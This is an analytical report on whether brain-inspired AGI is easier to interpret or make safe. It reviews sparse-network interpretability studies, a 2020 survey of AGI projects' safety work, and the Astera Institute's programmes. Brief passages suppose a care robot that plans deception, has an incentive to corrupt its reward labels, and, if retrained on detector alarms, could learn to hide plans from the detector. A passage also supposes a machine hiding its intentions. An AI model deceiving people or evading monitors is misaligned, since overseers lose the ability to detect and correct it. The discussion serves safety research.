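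The model keeps track of what it has read by changing the connections between its neurons, which the team calls synapses. When activity in one neuron leads another to fire, the synapse between them strengthens. Neuroscientists have long proposed this rule, called Hebbian learning, for real brains. Only about 5% of the neurons are typically active at once, so each new piece of text changes few synapses. In one experiment, between 4% and 7.5% of the neurons in one layer were active while the model took in a new random word, but only about 2.5% when the word repeated. A burst of activity could therefore help an inspector find text that is new to the model.

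The team trained a model on translated proceedings of the European Parliament and found what they call a "currency synapse". It strengthened after currency names in both English ("British Pound") and French ("livre sterling"). To check this, they had ChatGPT write 50 sentences about European currencies and 50 about European politics that didn't mention currencies. Across all possible pairs of one sentence from each set, the currency sentence had the higher synapse value about 95% of the time.

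This is good evidence that the synapse tracks something to do with money, but much weaker evidence that synapses in general represent single concepts, because Kosowski and colleagues found their examples by searching for synapses that separated one kind of sentence from another. A version of the model with 25 million parameters has 32,768 neurons, and so more than a billion possible pairs. We can infer little about the rest from a few successes among so many. The comparison sentences also made the test easy, and a harder one would include sentences about prices, banks or trade that named no currency.

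In the test, the researchers also only observed the synapse. If they had weakened it and the model had begun to mistranslate "pound", we would know that the model used it.

The loss in performance appears to be small. In Pathway's own tests, the model did about as well as a transformer of GPT-2's design with the same number of parameters, from 10 million to 1 billion. But that design dates from 2019, and leading models have since become far more capable.

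### Readable circuits without a brain

The best evidence that sparsity makes a model easier to interpret comes from OpenAI researchers who weren't trying to imitate a brain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

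They then chose 20 simple tasks and looked for the smallest circuit in the model that could do each one. To test a circuit, they froze everything outside it at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. When the team disabled only the circuit, performance collapsed, so the model was relying on it.

One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another registers whether it is single or double. A part that looks back through the text then copies the type to the end. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

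In another task, the model has to decide whether to close one list or a list inside a list. Gao and colleagues found that it estimates the depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. A good explanation should yield predictions like this, and neither the wiring diagrams nor the currency synapse had provided one this specific.

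Gao and colleagues spent roughly a day of a researcher's time on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. Computing is a much bigger obstacle than researchers' time, because sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much of it as ordinary models of the same ability. A training run that normally takes a week would take between 2 and 19 years on the same machines. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

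A follow-up from July 2026 tested whether the readability extends beyond tasks picked by hand. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined individual weights in OpenAI's model and three others. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Set one weight to zero and record where in a text the model's predictions change.
2. Have a language model write short rules for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking".
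3. Switch the weight back on only where a rule applies. A good rule restores most of the lost performance, and its opposite restores little.
4. Repeat the test on text that the rule's author has not seen.

In OpenAI's model, 15% of the non-zero weights had a rule that met the strictest standard used. The fairest comparison is between two models with the same architecture, both trained on simple stories. The rate was 9.6% in the sparse model and 1.5% in the ordinary one. In Pythia-70m, another ordinary model, it was 0.4%.

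Sparsity clearly helped, but 85% of the working weights in the best model still had no short description that passed. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

These models are transformers trained by the usual methods, and they are easier to interpret because of a single property, sparse connections, which engineers can add without knowing any neuroscience. Brains have sparse connections too, so someone could still count this as a success for resemblance to the brain.

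### What neuroscientists would make of a chip

Brains have most of the properties in the table and remain very hard to understand, partly because neuroscientists have poor access to them. They can record only a small share of a person's neurons, and they can't remove a cell, watch what happens and put it back.

Many in the field therefore hope that more data will bring understanding. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested that hope on the 6502, a 1970s chip that engineers already understand completely and that was used in early home computers and games consoles. They simulated the chip so that they could record or disable any transistor. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours, and studied it with popular neuroscience methods.

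One method was to disable the transistors one at a time and check which games would still start. Some transistors were essential to only one game. Each performs a small logical operation that the game happens to need. The reasoning used in studies of brain damage could lead researchers to call one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor", even though no part of the chip is devoted to Donkey Kong.

Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors whose switching tracked the brightness of the screen, and averaged activity across whole regions of the chip, as neuroscientists do when they record from many cells at once. They found many patterns, but these did not explain how the chip works. Transistors form logic gates, gates form adders and memory registers, these carry out instructions, and a long list of instructions makes up the game. The methods linked individual transistors directly to the game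 and missed the levels in between.

The currency synapse could be misleading in the same way. It might be part of how the model represents money, or it might do some smaller job that sentences about currencies usually require. OpenAI's quotation circuit is more convincing because the researchers followed the information through each step.

The study also casts doubt on the idea that brain-like properties are enough to make a system interpretable. The chip has only a few thousand transistors, with few connections each, many of them short, and its modules have fixed roles. The standard methods still failed, so a readable structure seems to help mainly people who already know what kind of explanation they are looking for.

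Artificial networks are easier to experiment on than brains. Researchers can record every unit, run the same input again with one weight changed, and then undo the change. They can also make a thousand copies and test each one differently. Jonas and Kording had nearly all of this access to their chip, so access isn't enough to make a system interpretable, but it does allow better experiments than theirs. For example, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could switch a weight on at chosen words and off everywhere else, and surgeons can't do this with a neuron.

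### Byrnes's four objections

In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Steven Byrnes gives four reasons not to rely on interpretability for brain-like AGI. He had kept meeting people who thought it was a "silver bullet".

He doubts that all learned knowledge can be put into words. His example is a charismatic salesperson, who uses thousands of habits and hunches that nobody could easily describe. Gao and colleagues similarly worry that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply. The currency synapse and the quotation circuit don't settle this, because people already have words for money and quotation marks.

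Byrnes also asks how anyone will deal with millions of entries in a world model if a single entry takes careful study. At a day per entry, a million entries would take one researcher about 4,000 years. Automation is a partial answer. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim had a language model write all their rules and a program test them, but most weights failed the test. People would also have to trust millions of descriptions that nobody had read.

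His next objection is that a brain-like AGI would keep learning. Liu and colleagues, Gao and colleagues, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim all studied networks that had finished training. The Dragon Hatchling is a partial exception, because its synapses change as it reads and watching them reveals something about its current state, but its trained weights stay fixed. A brain-like AGI could change its long-term knowledge and its desires during a day's work, so inspectors might have to keep pausing it to inspect it again.

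His last objection is that a firm that keeps pausing its AGI will lose to "the more careless firm down the block". The figures for sparse models make this problem look worse, since few companies would choose to pay 100 times as much for the same ability.

Byrnes has heard people argue that a brain-like AGI would be easier to interpret than a language model. He calls this a red herring because all four problems would remain either way. That seems slightly too strong. If a brain-like design cut the time needed to understand an entry from a day to a minute, the workload would shrink and each pause would be shorter. The experiments so far give little reason to expect that resemblance to the brain alone would reduce the time this much.

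### One safeguard among several

The best reply to Byrnes is that interpretability doesn't have to make AI safe on its own. He agrees and says he is happy to use it as one component of a plan. His employer, the Astera Institute, also funds an interpretability group called Simplex.

Inspecting a sparse model is much easier if it has a limited role, because inspectors no longer have to read everything. Gao and colleagues suggest training one to mirror an ordinary model only on a narrow set of tasks, such as those involving deception or the pursuit of goals. As a first step, they linked small sparse models to an ordinary one. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and transferred the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single quotation mark.

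The engineers of a care robot could do something similar with a handful of concepts, such as its off switch and the patients' alarm bell. They could check these every night while the robot charged, so the checks would take little working time. This partly answers Byrnes's points about workload and competition. It does less to address knowledge that is hard to describe, and the robot could still change between checks.

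A detector for one concept would also need other safeguards alongside it. Suppose one in 1,000 of the robot's plans involves deceiving someone, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of honest plans. Out of 10,000 plans, it would raise 9 true alarms and about 500 false ones. With so many false alarms, shutting the robot down at every one would not be sensible, but staff could review about 500 plans much more carefully than 10,000. Limits on what the robot can do without permission might stop the deceptive plan that the detector missed.

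This works best if the safeguards fail for different reasons. Byrnes's tentative plan for social drives could weaken that independence, because its reward function would rely on the programmers' labels for emotion concepts. The robot would have an incentive to make those labels inaccurate, so they would be a poor independent check. Engineers would need to keep some detectors out of training and avoid retraining the robot every time one of them raised an alarm. Such retraining could gradually teach it to have the same plans in a form the detector doesn't recognise.

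## How much safety work do brain-inspired programmes do?

In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues surveyed the world's AGI projects for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, to try to find out how many were doing safety work of any kind. The survey came out two years before ChatGPT, so it describes the field as it was then, but it rates brain-inspired projects and their rivals by the same rules.

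### How the survey worked

Fitzgerald and colleagues searched Google, LinkedIn, the company database Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub for projects trying to build AGI. They also read three years of papers from the field's main journal and conference. Between June and September 2020, they collected what each project had made public, searching mostly in English.

A project counted if it had published anything, even a blog post, from 2018 to 2020. The 72 projects therefore include Uber AI Labs, although Uber had already closed it. Groups that worked only on deep learning did not count unless they said they were trying to build AGI, because there were too many to examine one by one.

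Each project received one of four ratings for its engagement with safety:

| Rating | What it means | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Has dedicated efforts to address AGI safety | 18 |
| Moderate | Acknowledges the issue but has no dedicated efforts | 12 |
| Dismissive | Argues that the concerns are wrong or misguided | 4 |
| Unspecified | Has published too little for a judgement | 38 |

Fitzgerald and colleagues also applied these rules to 70 projects from 2017 and got almost the same result, with 16 active, 11 moderate, 4 dismissive and 39 unspecified.

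The "unspecified" rating is the hardest to interpret, because a project could receive it for ignoring safety or for working on safety in private. Fitzgerald and colleagues accept that public sources may exaggerate the neglect of safety, but they think the data strongly suggest that it was widespread. They are probably right about the field as a whole, since it would be odd for 38 projects to all do safety work without mentioning it, but the rating is much weaker evidence about any single project.

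The rules for mixed cases were generous: a project with some safety work counted as active even if its leader thought most of the concerns were nonsense. One of the 18 active projects was Susaro, a small company that was not brain-inspired. It promised systems for which becoming unfriendly would be "virtually impossible", and its founder had written that a whole class of AGI doomsday scenarios was logically incoherent.

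### The brain-inspired projects in 2020

The survey has no category for brain-inspired projects, but 14 of the 72 it covers seem to fit. The staff numbers below are rough, because Fitzgerald and colleagues also considered funding and publications when they judged a project's size.

| Project | Full-time staff | Rating | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leabra | 5 to 15 | Active | One paper from 2017 with initial ideas for safer brain-like AGI |
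| Vicarious | 30 to 50 | Active | A website that discusses safety at length and promises high standards of industrial safety |
| Whole Brain Architecture Initiative | 5 to 15 | Active | Its claim that a first AGI built to resemble people is a relatively safe choice |
| Brain Simulator II | Up to 5 | Moderate | A chapter on threats from AGI in its creator's book |
| Numenta | 5 to 15 | Dismissive | Hawkins's statement in 2015 that he saw no threat to humanity |
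| Cerenaut Research | 5 to 15 | Dismissive | A blog post that criticises groups concerned with existential risk |
| Human Brain Project | 50 or more | Unspecified | None |
| Blue Brain | 50 or more | Unspecified | None |
| Brain-inspired AI group, Chinese Academy of Sciences | 15 to 30 | Unspecified | None |
| Mindtrace | 5 to 15 | Unspecified | None |
| China Brain Project, Optimizing Mind, Prome, True Brain Computing | Up to 5 each | Unspecified | None |

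Three of the 14 brain-inspired projects (21%) were active on safety, compared with 15 of the other 58 (26%). Safety activity was unspecified for about half of each group. A slightly different choice of projects would change these percentages, so the difference is not a good reason to think brain-inspired projects were unusually careless. Two of the four dismissive projects were brain-inspired, which fits the confidence of people like Hawkins, but four is too few to support a general claim.

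Fitzgerald and colleagues based their safety rating of Leabra, a university project that models the brain's learning in detail, on a single paper. They seem to have been unsure how much weight to give it, because they rate Leabra as active in its own entry but write elsewhere in the survey that the paper should have made the rating moderate.

The ratings for Numenta and the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative are also hard to reconcile. Hawkins said that intelligent machines would be safe, and Numenta was rated dismissive, while the Initiative said that machines resembling people would be relatively safe and was rated active. The Initiative did treat safety as a reason to choose one design over another, whereas Hawkins denied that there was a threat. But neither statement is safety research, and the ratings alone make the two organisations look further apart than they were.

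Vicarious's safety rating rose from moderate in the 2017 survey to active in 2020, based on its website. Robotics companies have to take industrial safety seriously because a robot arm can injure the person next to it. However, a company can prevent such injuries with cages and emergency stops without learning anything about how to give an AGI good motives. The active rating is consistent with co-founder Dileep George's view that there was little need to plan safety far ahead.

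The rating "dismissive" can be misleading too. Cerenaut, an Australian company, argued in a blog post that public debate about distant existential risks was distracting people from the damage that AI was already doing. Fitzgerald and colleagues mention job loss, racial bias and misinformation as its concerns. Cerenaut and the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative were also official partners, despite their opposite ratings.

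### How the other projects earned their ratings

Projects with no connection to the brain sometimes received the same ratings on equally thin evidence. Cyc, a long-running attempt to write common sense down as logical statements, was rated active because its commercial partner advertised software that justified its conclusions. Binary Neurons Network was rated moderate because its Russian author wrote that AI was certainly unsafe and that people's only hope was for it to take pity on them.

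Fitzgerald and colleagues also drew the line between AGI safety and ordinary safety differently for different projects. They rated FLOWERS, a French robotics project, as active on safety because it had studied safety in interactions between people and robots. Microsoft's AI group had paid extensive attention to aircraft safety, but they considered this too narrow and rated the group's safety engagement as unspecified.

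The brain-inspired projects in the survey were about as likely as the others to be active on safety, but the most substantial work was being done elsewhere. OpenAI and DeepMind were collaborating on long-term safety research, including ways to train a system from people's preferences, and the Czech company GoodAI reported a dedicated safety team. The survey records no such collaboration or team at any brain-inspired project.

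### The Human Brain Project's ethics work

The Human Brain Project brought together about 140 institutions, with a budget of around $1 billion over ten years. It did a lot of work on ethics without working on alignment, and much of its ethical concern was about how other people might use its results.

One example is dual use, where research done for peaceful purposes can also have military uses. The European Union's funding restricted the Project to civil purposes, but the Project published science openly, so armed forces could read it too. A report by the Project discusses how to restrict military applications of open research, and the Project had expressed concern that armed forces might use open-source code for harm. The Project also hoped that simulating brains would reduce the need for experiments on animals.

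These questions concern how people carry out research and use what they learn, whereas alignment concerns what a machine pursues. Suppose the Project had published a good model of how the brain directs attention. Dual-use reviewers would ask whether an army could put the model in a drone. Alignment researchers would ask whether the drone's software would pursue the targets its operators intended, or whatever happened to score well on its reward function. A machine can be well or badly aligned whether its operators' intentions are good or bad.

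The Project had a decent reason to concentrate on research ethics, because a simulated patch of cortex with no task or reward gives researchers little to align. Alignment would have been more relevant to the Project's neurorobotics work, which connects brain models to robot bodies, because something has to determine how a robot acts.

### The programmes in late 2026

Several of the organisations in the 2020 survey have since closed or changed hands, and newer companies have taken their place. The table lists eight programmes and their safety-related work. "None found" means that a search found no such work, though some may exist.

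| Programme | Work that bears on safety | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Astera Institute | Employs Steven Byrnes to study alignment and funds Simplex, an interpretability group | How to give a brain-like AGI good motives, and how to read what a system represents |
| AMI Labs | Plans to build guardrails into its systems; safety staff, policy and outside evaluation: none found | Whether a plan breaks a limit that engineers have set |
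| Thousand Brains Project | Safety policy: none found | |
| Pathway | Interpretability experiments on its own language model | Whether people can read a model's state and predict its behaviour |
| Liquid AI | A 2020 paper by two of its later founders, Lechner and Hasani, on a small network that steers a car | Whether people can audit a controller |
| Conscium | Funded work on principles for consciousness research and develops tests for AI agents | Whether machines could suffer, and whether agents behave as they should |
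| Brain-inspired AI group, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Simulations of agents with artificial empathy | Whether shared pain leads an agent to help |
| VERSES | Proposals for explainable agents and support for a technical standard, until it ended its AI research in June 2026 | Whether people can trace a decision |

Astera is the only one of the eight known to employ someone mainly to work on alignment. Pathway, Liquid AI's founders and VERSES all worked on making systems easier to understand. This could help with safety, but customers also want it, so their interest in it doesn't depend on believing that AGI could be dangerous. The Chinese group has changed the most since the 2020 survey, which found nothing to rate for it, because its work on empathy is explicitly about how machines treat others.

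AMI Labs makes the most prominent safety promise of the eight. It repeats the promise to job applicants in its *General Application* (2026), and Headline's *Advanced Machine Intelligence* describes agents that plan "subject to safety guardrails". Neither page says who will test the guardrails or what the company will do if they fail.

NeuronFeed, a start-up directory, lists AMI Labs' leaders as a chief executive, a chair, a chief science officer, a chief research and innovation officer and a vice-president for world models. None of these titles includes the word "safety". This is weak evidence, since a safety team could report to any of these people without being listed. But the company has raised enough money that it could presumably afford one.

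The Thousand Brains Project is harder to judge because it is small and its staff may not share the views of Hawkins, its most famous member. According to The NonProfit Times' *NPO Launched For Neuroscience Sensorimotor*, he became a research adviser and board member of the new organisation and kept his seat on Numenta's board. He therefore still has influence over both, and his opinion of the risk, which led to Numenta's rating as dismissive, has hardly changed.

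The Project's software is also open-source, so if a system turns out to be dangerous, the Project can't take back code that other people have already copied. If it ever wants a safety policy, it would do better to write one before its software becomes very capable.

Some programmes are too new to judge. Flourish, for example, is still buying the microscopes it needs to study the cortex. Even if it had published nothing about safety, that would be weak evidence of how it will behave once it has a working system.

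None of the work in the table sets a capability threshold at which a programme would stop or add protections. Most major AI developers have adopted frontier safety policies, according to the *Careers* page of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and helped to propose such policies. In these policies, a company typically says which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what safeguards it will then need. Outsiders can hold the company to that standard, although the company usually wrote it.

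### Why so few have safety teams

A programme with seven employees may have nobody to spare for safety work. The 2020 survey gives this explanation some support. Only four of the 30 smallest projects (13%), those with up to about five full-time staff, were active on safety, compared with 30% of projects with about 5 to 15 staff and 37% of larger ones.

But size doesn't fully explain how much safety work a project does. The survey's four largest projects were OpenAI, DeepMind, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. The first two were rated active on safety, and the two brain projects were rated unspecified. Leabra and the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative were no bigger than Numenta but were also rated active. A small team can't run a large testing programme, but it can write a paper or a two-page policy.

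Another possible explanation is that these programmes have built nothing dangerous. AXIOM, for example, only played simple video games. According to Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, AMI Labs was still doing fundamental research in March 2026. It planned to train its models on more video before testing applications with industrial partners.

This is a good reason not to pay outside experts to check whether AXIOM can help someone build a weapon, but a weaker reason to do no alignment research. If Byrnes is right that making a machine care about people could take longer than making it intelligent, a programme that waits for its system to become capable will start too late. A programme could also decide in advance, with very little effort, what would count as dangerous. For example, AMI Labs could say that it will commission an outside test before any system controls machinery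 near people.

Academic norms may also affect how much safety work programmes do. In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Baum (2017) found that academic projects were less likely than corporate ones to be active on safety and tended to describe their goal as advancing knowledge. In their summary of the 2020 survey, Fitzgerald and colleagues also describe a cluster of academic projects that pursued knowledge and were not active on safety.

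The numbers behind this explanation are not very striking, though. In 2020, 5 of 13 purely academic projects (38%) were active or moderate on safety, compared with 19 of 42 purely corporate ones (45%). One more academic project would have closed the gap. The gap was wider between projects with different stated goals. Of those that stated only the goal of advancing knowledge, 4 of 11 were active or moderate, compared with 11 of 20 that stated only the goal of benefiting humanity. Even this may partly reflect how the projects present themselves, since a company that tells the public it will benefit humanity has a reason to mention safety too.

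The Human Brain Project also suggests that academics don't simply neglect ethics. Universities have long reviewed experiments on people and animals, and more recently they have considered dual use. They have no comparable tradition of asking what goals an AI system will have, so a neuroscientist could satisfy every ethics committee without encountering that question.

Programmes may also be doing safety work that they haven't published. Fitzgerald and colleagues found six projects that were running in 2017 but had no public presence until later. If a whole project can go unnoticed for a year or more, a few people working on safety inside a company easily could too. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest interviewing the people involved, which would help to show whether such work exists. Secrecy seems a little less likely at AMI Labs, because the company already uses safety to attract recruits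 and customers, and a safety team would strengthen that pitch. Unpublished work also does less good, since outsiders can't check it or build on it.

The remaining explanation is that people such as Hawkins and LeCun believe their approach is safe by design. Someone who believes this may see no need for a separate safety team, because the system's designers are already doing the safety work. Hawkins also wrote in 2017 that humanity's survival might depend on building truly intelligent machines, which would make any delay look harmful.

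The attitude isn't limited to people who study the brain. The founder of Monad, another small company in the 2020 survey, said that nobody would need to think about safety if AGI was built properly. A properly built bridge won't fall down either, but engineers still calculate the loads and have someone else check the figures. AMI Labs could likewise have outsiders check its guardrails, so that it finds out about any failure before its customers do.

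Small teams and confidence in the design probably explain the limited safety work better than the other factors do, but public documents don't show which of the two matters more. AMI Labs may provide a test because it has enough money to grow quickly. If its size was the main obstacle, it will probably appoint people to work on safety as it grows. If it has hundreds of engineers in a few years and still has nobody assigned to look for flaws in the guardrails, confidence in the design will be the more likely reason.

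## How has the Astera Institute combined brain-like AGI with alignment research?

The well-funded Astera Institute employs Steven Byrnes to work on alignment. It also pays other people to build brain-like AGI, which Byrnes considers dangerous by default. His research could make these systems safer if their builders use it, but the two efforts may have little connection beyond their shared funding.

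Jed McCaleb, who made a fortune from the cryptocurrency projects Ripple and Stellar, founded Astera in 2020 with his spouse, the biologist Seemay Chou. He knows the case for worrying about AGI. Astera reports that he has donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and The Org's *Jed McCaleb* lists him as a MIRI adviser.

### Obelisk

Astera's *Charting a path towards thinking machines* describes Obelisk, its AGI laboratory, as a team with a "neuroscience-informed approach to engineering AGI". The team worked on how an agent keeps learning as its surroundings change, how it works out which of its actions led to a rare reward, and how it develops the ability to plan.

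Solving any of these would make an agent more capable. The problem of rare rewards is also close to Byrnes's subject, but Obelisk's researchers asked how an agent should learn from its rewards, while Byrnes asks what the rewards should be.

An undated Astera staff list links six people to Obelisk: four engineers, Byrnes, and the chief scientist, Randall O'Reilly, who builds computer models of how neurons produce learning, memory and self-control. *Charting a path towards thinking machines* names only McCaleb and Gary Miguel as Obelisk's leaders. It gives Miguel's title as vice-president of engineering, while the staff list has him as a senior engineer, so the list is probably older. O'Reilly is now an Astera fellow.

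Seth Herd, who worked with O'Reilly on the 2017 paper behind Leabra's safety rating, also joined Astera. Herd writes in his online profile that he modelled the brain until the end of 2022 and became reluctant to publish his full theories in case they sped up AI. He then moved to alignment full-time as an Astera research fellow, working mainly on agents built from language models. He doesn't mention Obelisk in the profile, and Astera's current list of fellows doesn't include him.

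In its descriptions of Obelisk, Astera names no papers, software or test results. The team may have produced some, but Astera did not require it to publish, so outsiders have little basis for judging what it achieved.

### What Byrnes could influence

*What is Obelisk's research agenda?*, an entry on an alignment reference site, instead describes the laboratory as focused on both the safety and the development of brain-like AGI. It credits the whole laboratory with Byrnes's two possible routes to alignment, "Controlled AGI" and "Social-instinct AGI", so a reader could easily conclude that Obelisk's engineers were working on them. An Astera job advert gave Obelisk's mission as producing AGI "in a safe, socially beneficial way", but listed the same three research problems.

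Byrnes began studying AGI safety in his free time in 2019 and later lived on grants. The Org's *Steven Byrnes* lists him as a research fellow at Astera since August 2022, with no direct reports and no team. Organisation charts on such sites are often incomplete, but this one agrees with Astera's own account, which includes him among the fellows it supports for several years so that they can pursue their projects "with maximum autonomy".

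That autonomy is valuable because nobody building AGI at Astera can easily tell Byrnes to drop an awkward question, but it gives him no authority over what they build. Judging by the public evidence, he had a title at Obelisk but no formal say over its research. He may have influenced Obelisk informally, though Astera describes no case in which his research changed an experiment or delayed a release.

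### A much larger programme

In December 2025, Astera (2025) announced a neuroscience programme under Doris Tsao, who is known for working out how the primate brain recognises faces. It promised her more than $600 million over ten years. Tsao thinks the brain builds its picture of the world from basic units, roughly as people build sentences from words. Her team will record brain activity to look for these units, then write new combinations into the brain and see whether they produce the expected experience. Astera calls Tsao's idea a hypothesis and expects to learn from testing it even if it is wrong.

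Two months later, McCaleb and Chou separated Astera's foundation, which handles money and administration, from its technical divisions, which run much like start-ups (*Sharpening Astera’s focus*, 2026). Each division has a leader with "CEO-like authority". Byrnes, like Astera's other fellows, comes under the foundation, so he is outside the division that builds AGI.

Two days later, McCaleb (2026) named Dileep George as head of AI in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* and committed over $1 billion to the AGI work over the coming decade. George had founded Numenta with Jeff Hawkins and later co-founded Vicarious. He came from Google DeepMind with a colleague, Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla, who will lead work on world models for long-range planning.

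QOSHE's *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint* (2026), a copy of a Forbes article, reports that George hoped to have 30 researchers by the end of the year. It treats the $600 million for neuroscience as separate from the $1 billion for AGI. If the two are separate, Astera will spend an average of at least $100 million a year on AGI and $60 million on neuroscience. Neither announcement gives a figure for alignment research.

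Astera's *Leadership* lists eight people, including George, Tsao and a head of open science, but nobody whose title includes responsibility for safety. Job titles are weak evidence, as with AMI Labs, but Astera has a leader for open science and none for AI safety, though both affect the whole institute.

### What George has said about risk

George's appointment makes his opinion of the risk matter more than it did when he ran a robotics company. While at Vicarious, George (2016) called apocalyptic scenarios a "hyperbolic misrepresentation of actual risks" in *Artificial Intelligence Is Going to Make the World ‘Thrive’*. The World Economic Forum had published the same article under the blunter title *No, the robots are not about to rise up and destroy us all*.

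His main example was a robot that dries up the oceans after someone asks it to dry up a spill. He thought a robot clever enough to find a way to do this would very likely also be clever enough to understand why it would be a problem. He added that researchers would have to give computers common sense before reaching even the first level of AI.

George is probably right that such a robot would understand the problem. But like Hawkins's robots on Mars, it would also need a motive to act on that understanding, and he doesn't address its reward function in his argument.

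George also expected AGI to arrive slowly, with each step towards it made public because the steps would be interesting and valuable in themselves. His prediction about publication has not held up well. The Forbes article points out that OpenAI published openly at first but stopped as it needed more capital and faced more competition.

His article mentions that Vicarious had contributed to an open letter on research priorities for the path to AGI, and he supported government help for people who lost jobs to automation. In an undated interview from the same period, Berlin Policy Journal's *Some Jobs Might Be Done Entirely by AI*, he suggested retraining or a basic income. But he doubted that anyone could regulate the development of AI without killing innovation. He said full automation was decades away, so people probably didn't have to worry about it yet. He also thought new tools help solve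 the problems they create, just as computers made viruses possible but also help fight them.

By 2024 George was at DeepMind. He wanted strong AI to remain a tool and not become a successor, as the title of his interview on the podcast The Trajectory says (*Keep Strong AI as a Tool, Not a Successor*, 2024). He expected AI to develop gradually, which would let people notice problems and adapt to them.

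Byrnes, who was already at Astera, publicly disagreed with George. Both expect the cortex's learning algorithm to be the key to AGI, and both doubt that language models will get there. But Byrnes thinks researchers should work out how to give such a machine good motives before they work out how the cortex learns. He argues that studying the cortex won't provide those motives, because people's drives come mainly from the hypothalamus and brainstem. He said he couldn't recall George ever discussing what would motivate an AGI.

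He also doubted that people would have time to adapt. A new kind of algorithm attracts little attention while it performs worse than language models. Once it performs well enough to alarm people, a dangerous AGI might follow in a couple of years, or immediately, because the chips and software to run it at scale will already exist. The machine might also hide its intentions, as Byrnes had argued against LeCun's plan to fix objectives as problems appear.

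The point about attention is a little weaker than it was in 2024, because a brain-inspired programme with $1 billion gets press coverage. However, journalists can report on the money without being able to tell how close the algorithm is to working. George could also fairly reply that Byrnes's two years is a guess. If the algorithm improves over ten years instead, outsiders will have much longer to study it.

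Byrnes called George brilliant and said he would be delighted to work with him on alignment. They now have the same employer, but George's division is doing its research in the order that Byrnes warned against. In July 2026, Astera's *Neuro-AI* listed six kinds of research problem, including what engineers can learn from the structure of the neocortex about flexible planning and learning from little data. None of the six was about drives or which goals an agent should have.

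The April version of Astera's *Neuro-AI* page opened with the obstacles on the path to "safe and successful AGI". Astera had removed that phrase by July. It still has a separate page about safety, so the removal may have been ordinary editing.

### Two meanings of "aligned"

McCaleb writes in his announcement that nobody yet knows how to build systems whose goals stay aligned with human values when circumstances change in ways the systems weren't trained for. He suggests that principles from biology could lead to systems "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive". In December, Astera had made almost the same claim about Tsao's research.

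"Aligned" refers to goals in the first statement and to ways of thinking in the second. Two chess players can perceive a position in the same way but want opposite results. If Tsao discovers how the brain represents an apple, engineers might build a machine that recognises apples as people do, but this wouldn't determine the machine's goals, such as whether to share the apples.

Neither announcement cites an experiment in which a brain-like system had better goals than another kind. McCaleb's closest evidence is George's record at Vicarious, where a program learned to solve CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that websites use to keep bots out, from about as few examples as a person would need. This is good evidence that ideas from the brain can make learning more efficient. For safety, it is, if anything, a small example of a human-like skill helping a machine get past a safeguard.

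According to QOSHE, McCaleb made a stronger argument to Forbes when he said there is a better chance of understanding an AI that works like the human brain than "this kind of abstract mathematical thing". George similarly hopes for designs that are more transparent and controllable than today's. Sharing concepts with an AI could help, for example with Byrnes's tentative plan for social drives. The plan requires programmers to find a machine's concept of sadness and label it, which would be easier if that concept resembled their own.

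But neuroscientists still struggle to explain brains, and the sparse networks researchers have found easiest to interpret were ordinary transformers. McCaleb's argument is also about how well people understand the machine. Better understanding would help them notice bad goals, but it wouldn't give the machine good ones.

McCaleb told Forbes that motivation is one of the elements missing from transformers. If his researchers add it, somebody will have to decide what the machine is motivated to do. That would be the natural point for Astera to bring Byrnes's work into its AGI programme, but Astera has not said whether it plans to.

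### What Astera would hold back

In its older description of Obelisk, Astera promises to "carefully consider the safety implications before releasing source code or publishing results" and says that the team assesses risks as it goes along "to ensure that we avoid danger". In the current version, *AI Safety*, Astera says that it continually assesses potential harms and evaluates "the implications of releasing code or publishing results". This wording omits "safety", "before" and the aim of avoiding danger. It commits Astera to slightly less, though the difference is small because the context makes clear that safety is the subject.

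Astera's statements about openness are firmer. McCaleb writes that the AGI work will follow Astera's commitment to open science, because distributed work advances AGI better than "locking insights away". Astera goes further on its foundation's page, writing that "everything we fund is released openly, as a record others can build on".

The two statements would conflict if George's team found a learning rule that let a cheap computer master a new trade in a week, before anyone knew how to write a safe reward function for it. The safety statement would require the team to think carefully about releasing the rule, while the foundation's statement would require the team to release it. Astera could reconcile the two by publishing nearly everything, but the word "everything" in the foundation's statement doesn't allow for exceptions.

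Astera's public statements on safety and openness include no rule for settling such a case. They don't specify which results would count as risky, who would decide, or what that person could do besides publish or refuse. Astera may have an internal procedure, but outsiders can't hold it to one they haven't seen. A short published rule could require someone outside the AGI division to review any large gain in learning ability, and let that person delay the release while alignment researchers study the method. Butlin and Lappas's principles for consciousness research take a similar approach to publication.

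There is also a good case for openness, because outsiders can't test whether a brain-like design is safer if they can't examine it. Astera argues that finding one such design to be much safer or more dangerous than the alternatives could steer the whole field in a better direction, but the field would have to hear about it. However, a team can often publish a warning and the tests behind it without releasing the training code. Herd, who has worked on this kind of research, chose to withhold some of his own theories.

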